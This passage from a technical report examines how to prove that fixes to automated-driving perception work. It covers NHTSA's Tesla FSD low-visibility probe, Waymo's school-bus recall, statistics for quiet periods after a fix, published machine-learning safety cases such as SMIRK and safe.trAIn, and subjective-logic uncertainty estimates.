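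NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation in March, counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla started to develop an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

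There may have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying them uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* puts the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million and describes this stage as often the last before a recall.

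### What "three of nine" can prove

Engineers analyse a past crash in this way by working out from its recordings what the updated software would have done. This can provide good evidence that a fix would not have helped. If the new monitor still detects nothing wrong in a recording full of glare, the update would not have warned that driver. Tesla's result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the update would have made no difference in six of the nine crashes, especially since Tesla had no obvious reason to understate the update's benefit.

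The evidence that the update would have prevented the other three is much weaker. An earlier alert prevents a crash only if the driver notices it, understands it and brakes in time. Tesla may also have designed the update around one or more of these crashes, in which case they would not be an independent test of it.

Nine crashes are also a very small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from all FSD crashes in poor visibility, which the labelling gap makes doubtful, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%. Because the analysis retests only old failures, it can't reveal new mistakes or false alarms on ordinary drives.

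NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the missing information on 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance. In software, a regression is usually something that worked in an earlier version and no longer does, much like a negative flip. NHTSA asked Tesla to define the term, to state whether the definition had changed over time, and to provide any comparisons of performance across versions. A narrower definition would lower the count even if the software had not improved.

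The letter also requests:

- the miles driven each month in each driving mode since July 2024
- the software version in each crash, and whether the car had particular visibility updates
- counts of true and false alarms, and of correct and missed detections, for two versions of the monitor
- the reduction in crash rate that Tesla expected from each relevant change, and the actual reduction, if any
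- the reasons for a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime

Crash records are hard to interpret because they reflect the software, the alert and the driver together. A quieter alert could lead to more crashes even if the monitor detected glare better than before, and a louder one could hide a decline in detection by preventing crashes. Tests of a monitor before release can examine its detections separately.

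Even if Tesla answers in full, NHTSA might be unable to calculate the most important rate, crashes per mile in glare before and after an update, because the request for mileage doesn't ask Tesla to separate the miles by software version or visibility. In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Nearly a year later, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it.

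Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on. The fault was in the prediction and decision logic, not in image recognition. The case is still relevant because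 proving a fix from field records is equally difficult for both kinds of fault.

Waymo found the first known event through its own monitoring, on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in these events and identified the cause. The company rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November, decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It knew of no collisions related to the fault, but knew of 12 related police citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

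The school district in Austin, Texas, gave a less favourable account. According to Community Impact, a local news outlet, the district had recorded 19 illegal passings by 20 November, about 1.5 a week. Five of them happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that it had updated the software. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" and asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Waymo refused. The district recorded another passing on 1 December, two weeks after the fix was complete.

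Waymo maintained that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. It also said, in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and that human drivers had committed more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's buses. Comparing the two groups would require knowing how many stopped buses each encountered. Even if that comparison favored Waymo's cars, they could still have the fault.

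The counts differ partly because people counted different things.

| Counted by | Event | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citation related to the recalled fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin school district | Any illegal passing of its stopped buses | Start of the school year to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin school district | The same | Start of the school year to late January 2026 | 23 |
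| Atlanta school district | Any illegal passing of its stopped buses | May to 11 November 2025 | 6 |
| Atlanta school district | The same | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 |

The January figures come from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), and the earlier Atlanta figure comes from *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Waymo says the recalled behaviour appeared only with the August release, so any passing of a stopped school bus in Atlanta before then must have had another cause, and a perfect fix for the recalled fault would not have prevented it.

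### A passing with a different cause

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

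This event differed from the recalled fault, in which the car moved off because its software calculated that it was blocking the bus. Here, the software requested help from a remote worker, who gave a wrong answer. The request may mean that the software was uncertain whether the lights were flashing, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Replaying recordings through the network would not have exposed this failure, because the test would not have included the remote worker.

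The January event counts against the fix if the records count every passing of a stopped school bus, but not if they count only those caused by the recalled fault. The narrower definition is right for deciding whether the engineers repaired the fault they had found, but a child getting off the bus is in the same danger whatever the cause. A safety case should therefore count every passing and record the cause separately.

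### Where the investigations stand

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The NTSB's investigation also appears to still be open.

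A fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the ten weeks before a fix and 15 in the 40 weeks after it, 60% came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 1 to 0.375. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo because the total is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

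However, Waymo's reply makes its November fix harder to defend. If the passings stopped in March, most of NHTSA's incidents happened between mid-November and March. That period is not much longer than the part of the school year before the fix, so the rate can't have fallen far unless the cars were encountering many more buses. If the passings continued after March, some of them led to no citation, so citations are a poor measure of the problem.

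### How long a quiet period has to last

The recall report's 12 citations can illustrate how much a quiet period proves. They occurred over about seven weeks, a rate of about 1.7 a week. The formula for collision-free kilometres also works for weeks, under the same assumptions. With nothing changed, two quiet weeks would have a probability of

e^(−1.7 × 2) = 3%.

Two weeks without an event are therefore decent evidence that something has changed, but not that the problem has nearly gone. To show a 90% reduction, the maker has to rule out rates above 0.17 a week. At 95% confidence, this takes 3/0.17, or about 18 weeks, without an event at constant exposure. One event in that time would raise this to about 28 weeks. Showing that the rate has at least halved takes less than four weeks without an event, while showing a 99% reduction takes about three and a half years.

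A fix that removed exactly 90% of the events would be very unlikely to pass this 18-week test, since about three events would still occur on average. A fix has to do much better than the claimed 90% to have a good chance of passing. If it removed 99% of the events, the chance would be about 74%.

These figures treat the old rate as known, although it comes from only 12 events. Suppose the rate after the fix is r times the old one. Given 12 events in total over the 7.1 weeks before the fix and the t weeks after it, the chance that all 12 came before it is

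(7.1 / (7.1 + rt))¹².

For two weeks with no change (r = 1), this gives 5% instead of 3%. For a 90% reduction (r = 0.1), the chance falls to 5% after about 20 quiet weeks. Regression to the mean can also make the improvement look larger than it is, because companies tend to act after an unusually bad spell.

Vehicles seldom encounter a hazard at a constant rate. The first two weeks after Waymo completed its fix included Thanksgiving, when schools close and their buses don't run. A July with few passings of stopped school buses would not show that the fix worked, for the same reason. If Waymo had kept its cars off the road at school times, as the district asked, the passings would have almost stopped and children would have been safer, but the records would have provided no evidence about the software.

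Austin's school district recorded 19 passings in about 13 school weeks up to 20 November, and four more in about seven school weeks up to late January. On this rough comparison, the weekly rate fell by roughly 60%, from about 1.5 to 0.6. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 90% to a slight increase, so Waymo's claim of a "material improvement" is plausible but not proved. The district was right that the passings had not stopped.

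The period since March is more favourable to Waymo. Excluding the summer holidays, it contains roughly 20 school weeks without a citation, about as many as the calculation requires for a 90% reduction. But this is evidence about the software in use since the spring, including any later changes, not about the November fix alone. It also depends on the police and schools having kept detecting and citing violations as before.

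### What to fix before the release

Many of these disputes arose because nobody outside the companies knew beforehand what would count as success. A developer can avoid that by publishing a field plan before the release. The plan should specify which event to count, how to measure exposure, how the developer logs software versions, who detects the events, and what result would make the developer withdraw the claim.

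In the night example, a suitable event would be a pedestrian in the car's path whom neither the network nor the monitor had reported by the time the car needed to brake. The plan shouldn't limit the count to crashes, which are too rare, or to misses with a particular cause. It also has to state how to count events that happen together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that five Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix on a single day in April 2026. If the same closure caused all five of these dangerous events, they are close to one independent observation.

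Such clusters make quiet periods less informative. If the 12 bus citations had come in four groups of three, each group with a shared cause, the chance of two weeks without a citation when nothing had changed would be about 33% instead of 3%.

Exposure should be the number of chances for the event to occur. For a fix to night detection, that is the number of pedestrians encountered at night, not the total distance driven. Counting the car's own detections would leave out the pedestrians it missed. Annotators can instead estimate the number from a random sample of raw recordings, including ones in which the car detected no pedestrians.

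The version log links every event and every encounter to the software the car was running. Waymo's rollout took 12 days, so some of the five Austin passings after 5 November may have involved cars that still had the old software, and a log would identify which ones. Waymo's update also contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, so even a perfect log could not have shown which change caused an improvement. To find that out, a developer has to release the changes separately or compare them in tests.

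A staged rollout can provide a control group if the developer randomly chooses which cars receive the update first. But at 1.7 events a week, the whole fleet would have only about three events in 12 days, even if no car had the fix. Leaving half the fleet on faulty software for months would provide better evidence, but it would be hard to justify to the people it endangers. A random rollout is therefore most useful for studying frequent, harmless events, such as slightly late detections.

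The events should also come from a source that does not depend on the system under test. Austin's school buses have cameras that film passing cars, whether or not Waymo's software notices anything wrong. Few weaknesses have such a convenient witness. A second source also helps to estimate how many events everyone missed. Suppose the bus cameras record 20 passings and the company's monitoring finds 15, with 12 in both sets. The monitoring has found 12 of the cameras' 20, or 60%, so if it finds 60% of all passings, the total is

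15 / 0.6 = 25.

The two sources together found 23, so they missed about two. This estimate assumes that the sources miss events independently. If both tend to miss passings in heavy rain, the true total is higher. Comparing rates before and after the fix also requires the share of events detected to stay the same. If it falls from 80% to 40%, the recorded rate halves even though the cars behave as before.

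The rule for withdrawing the claim should give a result sooner than the test that would prove it. For a claimed 90% reduction from 1.7 events a week, the developer might agree to withdraw the claim if at least three events occur in the first four weeks. That many events would occur about 3% of the time if the claim were true, and about 97% of the time if nothing had changed. If the fix had only halved the rate, the rule would lead to withdrawal about two thirds of the time, so the count has to continue after the fourth week.

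The plan also has to state what happens to the cars when the developer withdraws the claim. Waymo's trouble with construction zones, which is closer to a weakness in perception, is an example. On 18 May 2026 seven of its cars entered closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into* quotes the company as saying that the software had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving and began to install an update on 16 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). In November California barred the cars from its freeways because of a series of such incidents. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*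 reports that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall over closed lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy. For the night example, the equivalent would be to bar the car from unlit roads until a new version had passed its tests.

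## Published safety cases and what their evidence showed

Field records mainly show outsiders what went wrong. A published safety case also shows what the developers claimed, how they tested those claims and which requirements the system failed. Few teams publish one, but four research efforts have published a complete case or large parts of one: SMIRK, a Swedish emergency-braking system; KI Absicherung, a German industry project on pedestrian detection; safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless trains; and a person detector for factories from the German research organisation Fraunhofer.

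### A complete case for a simulated car

Borg and colleagues (2022) published the whole safety case for SMIRK's machine-learning component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, and released the software and the data. SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on country roads in a driving simulator. A radar reports any object that the car would hit within four seconds, and a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A run-time monitor uses an autoencoder to reject detections that look unlike the training data. If the detection also passes a simple plausibility check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

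The team deliberately kept the operational design domain (ODD) small. It covers a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with clean sensors, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method that grew out of work by Picardi and colleagues. In its six stages, engineers define the component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, justify the data, train the network, verify it on data that had no influence on training, and test it inside the system. Each stage ends with a written argument, and the full process produces 34 items of evidence and documentation.

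SMIRK's images show eight digital people. The team used three for development, two for internal tests and three for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had no part in training the network ran the verification, with these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
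| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone exceeded the limit on false detections here and in the internal tests, where it made 0.42 false detections per 100 images. The team had chosen the network's confidence threshold to meet that limit on the development data, but the threshold did not meet it with new people and objects. With the monitor, the system met all four limits, and the paper concludes that SMIRK satisfies every requirement.

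The last row is less convincing than it looks because the team tested against a limit of 3%, while its own requirements allow two or more misses in only 1% of five-frame sequences. The network alone meets both limits, but the system with the monitor meets only the 3% limit.

### How the monitor affected different people

The monitor cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The subgroup results cover all distances and show which people the system missed.

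| Group in the verification data | Images | Misses, network alone | Misses with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Children | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| People cut off by the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

The construction worker is the only man in these images, so he accounts for more than nine in ten of the extra misses. His work clothes were probably too different from the casual and business dress of the three people in the autoencoder's training data. All the extra misses were within 50 metres. Based on the published counts, the system missed him in about 8% of his images at that range, which is above the 7% limit, although it easily met the limit for the three people together. Under the requirements, the system must also detect pedestrians whatever their appearance.

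Borg and colleagues examined one weak group in detail, the child, who was the hardest of the three people for the network alone to detect. With the monitor switched on, the system missed the child in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres, and most of the other misses happened beyond 80 metres, outside the ODD. But at close range, the monitor made the construction worker the hardest to detect. A team should therefore repeat its subgroup analysis after adding a monitor, just as it would after retraining.

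With the monitor, the system also missed 22% of the people cut off by the edge of the image, compared with 16% without it. The team recorded this weakness in its log of known errors.

Accepting some misses in return for fewer false alarms can be reasonable in a driver-assistance system. The team judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK misses, but has almost no chance to counteract sudden, unnecessary braking. However, the benefit was smaller than the drop from 330 to 23 false detections suggests, because about half of the 330 were badly fitting boxes around the child, for whom braking would have been right. Also, once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, even if the rejection was wrong.

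The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape, such as a cone. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity for every pedestrian and never braked for a shape. It still hit two pedestrians, who started only 15 and 20 metres in front of the car. The team repeated all the scenarios, randomly changing the numerical settings by up to 10%, and SMIRK passed again. The team chose the scenarios to cover combinations of settings, so they are not a random sample of encounters. Even if the 50 runs with pedestrians were independent and representative, they would only support an upper limit of about 6% on the rate of failures to brake.

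### What a simulated test can't cover

The verification data contains 208,884 images but shows only three people. For a claim about how well the network handles different appearances, the number of independent observations is much closer to three than to 208,884. The paper gives no confidence intervals for its failure rates.

The authors acknowledge the simulator's other limits. Apart from clouds moving across the sky, the scenes barely vary, and nothing appears on the road unless someone has scripted it. A few simple shapes therefore stand in for every animal, bin and road sign that a real car might mistake for a person. All the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, so the tests provide little evidence about the radar. The authors also found the autoencoder unreliable at close range and switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

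"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" concludes that the evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's small operational design domain, but doesn't systematically analyse how the safety case would apply to a real vehicle. The conclusion is reasonable for the average result in the simulator, but not for the construction worker.

### Eighty mitigations for pedestrian detection

KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI") tackled the harder problem of detecting pedestrians in city traffic. Volkswagen led its 24 partners from July 2019 to June 2022, with a budget of €41 million. In *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, Hüger (2021), of Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, describes an argument that starts with the known weaknesses of neural networks. For each weakness, the partners were to state a requirement, choose a metric, apply a mitigation and use the metric to show the mitigation's effect. The evidence workstream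 that Burton and colleagues describe was part of this project.

The partners were developing and evaluating about 80 mechanisms. Hüger explains three in some detail:

- AugMix, an augmentation method, is meant to make the network less brittle. The project planned to judge it by performance on corrupted images.
- A Wiener filter cleans each image before the network processes it. Deliberate attacks on an image leave a pattern that is hard to see in the picture but obvious in its frequencies, so the software converts the image to frequencies, weakens the affected ones and converts it back.
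- Monte Carlo dropout, a way to estimate uncertainty, addresses unreliable confidence scores.

His list also includes adversarial training, active learning and checks on heat maps. fortiss' *KI Absicherung* describes the work of one partner, a research institute, including a way to calculate how much an image can change before the network stops detecting the objects in it.

Hüger gave his overview nine months before the project ended, and it contains no miss rates from before and after a mitigation. The overview is evidence that the partners had a sensible method and a long catalogue, but it doesn't show how many more pedestrians any network detected. Hendrycks and colleagues measured gains from AugMix, but they tested it on classifiers of ordinary photographs, so those gains don't show how much it would improve pedestrian detection. The Wiener filter is meant for deliberate attacks, so a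 good result would support a claim about attacks, not about pedestrians at night.

If none of the 80 mechanisms worked and each had a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, about four would still pass. A safety case that cites the successes therefore has to report the failures too.

### An argument for driverless trains

The safe.trAIn project, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, aimed to produce a safety case for a regional train that has no staff on board and must detect obstacles on open track. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) notes that no safety standard at the time described how to develop or assure such machine-learning systems, so the project had to work out its own approach.

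*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) summarises the resulting argument, which has five pillars. Fraunhofer's final report on its share of the project, by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, describes work relevant to each pillar.

| Pillar of the argument | Related work by Fraunhofer |
|---|---|
| Development processes suited to machine perception | A development cycle in which test results feed into the safety case |
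| Unconventional forms of redundancy | An example safety case for the component that merges perception results |
| Enough understanding of what causes the system's behaviour | A comparison of four explanation methods, which the partners then rated in a survey |
| Tests on real and simulated data | Tests of a person detector on public railway images, and contributions to a virtual test field |
| Monitoring in operation | A detector of unfamiliar objects, tried on images with inserted obstacles |

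The project considered it acceptable for the system to fail 1% of the times it has to respond. By the zero-failure formula, supporting this limit would require 299 independent encounters without a failure. The project's own recordings from a railway test site contained two people.

Thomas and Conrad describe how hard it is to justify such a target by comparison with a human driver. A simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to a strict target. But other work suggests that train drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, because they see the obstacle too late to stop.

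Fraunhofer tested an unfinished version of the person detector on RailSem19, a public set of railway images. The detector found 849 of 4,995 people, or 17%, and made 69 false detections. Many of the people were so far away or so small in the image that missing them may not matter, so the result can't be compared directly with the 1% target. The analysts proposed that the detector should not miss anyone 36 pixels tall but could miss people less than 30 pixels tall. They said that safety engineers would have to decide who counts as relevant.

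Even so, some misses revealed real weaknesses. The detector found one person but missed another standing next to them, missed several people in crowded streets, and missed everyone in some scenes. It also mistook parts of the railway for people. The analysts suggested that the developers might exclude inner cities from the ODD.

One of the project's metrics scored this inspection by dividing the hours an analyst spent looking for weaknesses by the hours considered necessary. The score drops to zero if the analyst finds an unacceptable weakness. The person detector scored zero. That result is informative, but a score of 1 would be weak evidence, because a careless analyst can spend the required time and find nothing.

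The detector of unfamiliar objects compares each part of an image with examples of the objects expected in the ODD, and flags anything that resembles none of them. It needs only five to ten example images for each kind of object. In pictures based on recordings from the test site, it flagged a person, a car and a shopping trolley on the track, as well as a small signal that wasn't on the list of expected objects. These are selected examples without a miss rate. Fraunhofer had to create the obstacle images because no public railway dataset contained real unfamiliar objects.

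The main gap in the safety case is that its measurements do not show that the 1% target was met. Schnitzer and colleagues had demonstrated their method on the train's track detector without setting its thresholds. Weiß and colleagues report that the metrics still had no thresholds when the safety case was assessed, so they could judge each metric's contribution only qualitatively. They also found no established way to decide how many metrics are enough. The project produced a structure for the argument and a set of measuring tools, but Fraunhofer's part of it did not produce measured proof that the system was safe enough.

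### Nine frames beside a robot arm

A smaller Fraunhofer project did set a numerical target. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues describe a system that has to stop a robot arm when a worker comes near, but not when a driverless transport vehicle does. Three ceiling cameras cover the area. The team followed the ISO/PAS 8800 cycle, which goes from safety requirements to data, algorithms, measurement and mitigation, then repeats.

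The team used the standards for machinery to derive a limit of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. They tested the person detector on 2,520 frames containing 7,532 labelled people, and it missed 1,897 of them, or 25%. They had looked for difficult cases, such as people carrying boxes or completely covered by their clothing, so the miss rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

To close the gap, the authors propose combining consecutive frames, so that the system fails only if it misses a person in all of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of n misses in a row is

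0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵,

which is true for nine frames or more. The authors state that this works only if the frames are independent and the detector has no systematic weaknesses. But they also show that it has some. It can miss a worker bending down to tie a shoe, and that worker looks much the same in the next eight frames. If only one miss in ten came from people whom the detector misses in every frame, about 2.5% of people would remain undetected, however many frames the system combined.

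The units also don't match. The limit applies to an hour of operation, whereas the formula gives the chance of failure for one group of nine frames. At ten frames per second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. If a worker stood beside the arm the whole time, the system would miss them in all nine frames of a group about once every 60 hours, even if every frame were independent. Meeting the hourly limit would take groups of 15 frames, and longer groups can delay the stop. At the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second that the team assumes, a worker covers 1.4 metres in nine frames and 2.4 metres in 15.

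The team grouped the detector's weaknesses by cause and considered mitigations for each:

- For people hidden behind objects, they chose several camera views.
- For unusual poses, they chose a conventional motion detector that doesn't use machine learning. It could help with a worker who is bending down, but not with one lying unconscious on the floor.
- For unusual clothing, they suggest more varied training images and methods that adapt a network to new conditions.

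Kurzidem and colleagues give no miss rates with and without these mitigations, and say that evaluating them will take another round of the cycle. They conclude from the first round that nobody can write a complete specification at the start, so the requirements have to change as the team learns more. They also report that it is difficult to break down a safety goal for the whole machine into a requirement for the network. They recommend counting misses directly instead of relying on mean average precision, and note that people still have to do much of the work by hand, such as inspecting frames for systematic errors.

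### Common and rare evidence

The four sets of publications compare as follows:

| Case | Measured before and after? | Test data independent of development? | Uncertainty stated? | Field data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Yes, for the monitor only | Yes, with new digital people and separate testers, but the same simulator | No intervals, but a frank account of the simulator's limits | None |
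| KI Absicherung | Planned, but Hüger gives no figures | Separate validation data, with no details of its independence | A method for the network's own uncertainty, but none for a mitigation's effect | None; synthetic images |
| safe.trAIn, Fraunhofer's part | No | Partly, using public railway images | No intervals; a qualitative judgement of the evidence | None from regular service; a few recordings from a test site |
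| Factory person detector | No | No, the team extended the test set as it found weaknesses | No interval, but a clear statement that the frames must be independent | None; laboratory recordings |

All four cases link known weaknesses to mitigations, and three report failure counts on test images. Only SMIRK gives figures from before and after a mitigation, in this case a monitor that the team could switch on and off without changing the network. None of these publications compares a retrained network with a control, gives a confidence interval for a miss rate or includes records from regular use.

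Four research projects, three of them German, are not a representative sample. Companies publish few complete safety cases, and Borg and colleagues describe legal liability as one reason. Their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and discussions between lawyers can halt such a project. The team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what, and added a warning against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

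Outsiders can't tell whether a manufacturer's internal case contains the controlled comparisons and field data that these four lack, or is weaker than any of them. Because the SMIRK team published its counts by subgroup, anyone can work out that its monitor often rejected the construction worker. If a company keeps its case private, only its own staff and the assessors could notice such a problem.

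## Combining evidence and estimating the uncertainty that remains

After testing, a developer has several separate results: a miss rate, a before-and-after comparison, a catch rate for the monitor and perhaps some field records. Someone has to use all of them to decide whether the car may drive at night. That decision involves both residual risk and assurance uncertainty. For one component, residual risk is essentially how often it will still fail. Assurance uncertainty is missing knowledge about whether the argument behind that failure rate is complete and valid.

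In the night example, the network and monitor together failed in 3.2% of 1,000 encounters, with an upper limit of about 4.3%. If the team recorded 10,000 encounters on the same streets and the rate stayed the same, the 95% interval would narrow to about 2.9% to 3.6%. But if customers also drive on darker streets, the true rate could lie far outside that interval, and more recordings from the original streets would not show this.

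### Where the doubt comes from

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes the problem as a gap between two failure rates. Testers measure the rate in a sample, but the safety claim is about the rate on the road, where some inputs are far more common than others. Assurance uncertainty is the doubt about how close the two rates are. It has several sources, shown here for the night example.

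| Source | Example | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requirements | The contract doesn't state whether it covers a person lying in the road | A simpler requirement to detect every obstacle, human or not |
| Unrepresentative data | All recordings come from one city in one autumn | Recordings from other places and seasons |
| Wrong labels | Annotators overlooked some of the people the network missed | A second set of annotators who also have lidar data |
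| Untested assumptions | The contract assumes a clean lens | Inspections of cars in use |
| Gaps in the argument | Nobody has shown that fewer missed pedestrians means fewer collisions | Tests of the whole vehicle |

Burton and Herd sort these doubts by how far numbers can help, using a scale by the economist Sheila Dow. A confidence interval deals with the lower two levels, which are randomness in the world and statistical confidence in a measurement. The third level concerns whether the evidence is complete. The fourth concerns whether people understand the situation well enough to know what evidence they need, and only judgement is available there. Burton and Herd place the definition of "pedestrian" at the fourth level in their analysis of a pedestrian detector, because engineers may not know which features of people or streets they have left out.

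### Opinions with a share for "don't know"

Subjective logic is a way to calculate with incomplete knowledge. It expresses what someone thinks of a claim as an opinion with three parts, belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to one. If a test produces r successes and s failures, then

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

With no tests, u is 1. The expected success rate is b + u/2, which counts half of the uncertain share as success and half as failure. Herd and colleagues used the same estimate for recall in fog and rain.

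Every opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is. Eight successes in ten tests give a wide curve, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 94%. With 800 successes in 1,000 tests, the interval is about 77% to 82%.

An opinion about the data can weaken an opinion about the test result. If t is the belief that the data is sound, the discounted opinion is

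b′ = t × b, d′ = t × d, u′ = 1 − b′ − d′.

Distrust therefore turns belief and disbelief into uncertainty. It doesn't count as evidence that the network fails.

Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, apply this to a network that recognises traffic signs. The network must recognise construction signs so that the car can return control to the driver before roadworks. It recognised 470 of 480, or 98%. The formulas give an opinion of (0.975, 0.021, 0.004) and an interval from 95.6% to 99.1%. Herd and Burton then discount this result by an opinion about how well the network's confidence scores match its accuracy, which reduces the lower bound to 94%. Finally, they discount it by how much of the operational design domain (ODD) the test data covers, which reduces the lower bound to 91% at 99% coverage and to 70% at 90% coverage.

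The discount for confidence scores is doubtful, because testers calculate recall by counting right and wrong answers, and overconfidence in the network does not change that count. Wrong labels are a better reason to distrust the measured recall.

### A calculation that depends on one guess

Suppose a network passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%, and the target is 98%. An independent check finds that 997 of 1,000 labels are correct. The team also claims, without evidence, that the test data is 99.5% representative of the road. The team can enter this claim as belief 0.99 and uncertainty 0.01, which gives an expected value of 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995. The table applies Herd and Burton's formulas to these inputs.

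| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected rate | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Label quality | 0.99501 | 0.00299 | 0.00200 | – | – |
| Representativeness | 0.99000 | 0 | 0.01000 | – | – |
| Tests, discounted for labels | 0.98999 | 0.00497 | 0.00504 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Tests, discounted for both | 0.98009 | 0.00493 | 0.01499 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

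The expected rate of 98.76% is still above the target, but the lower end of the interval is well below it. The label check alone would have left the lower end at 98.2%, so the verdict depends on the team's belief of 0.99, the only number without evidence. If the team had entered 0.999 instead, the lower end would have been almost exactly 98%.

Under the formulas, a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01 correspond to 198 successful checks and no failures. Nobody made 198 checks of representativeness, and it isn't clear what a single check would be. The discount also makes the final interval as wide as if the team had run about 131 tests instead of 40,000. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further studies are needed to show how well such distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

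A defensible figure for representativeness would have to come from outside the test set. The team could compare the shares of rain, darkness and cyclists in its recordings with those in fleet data, or test the network in a second city and see how much the result changes. Until then, it should report the verdict for several values of representativeness instead of choosing one. The team also has to derive the 98% target from a safety goal outside the calculation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addresses this step for aircraft.

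### When an assumption fails

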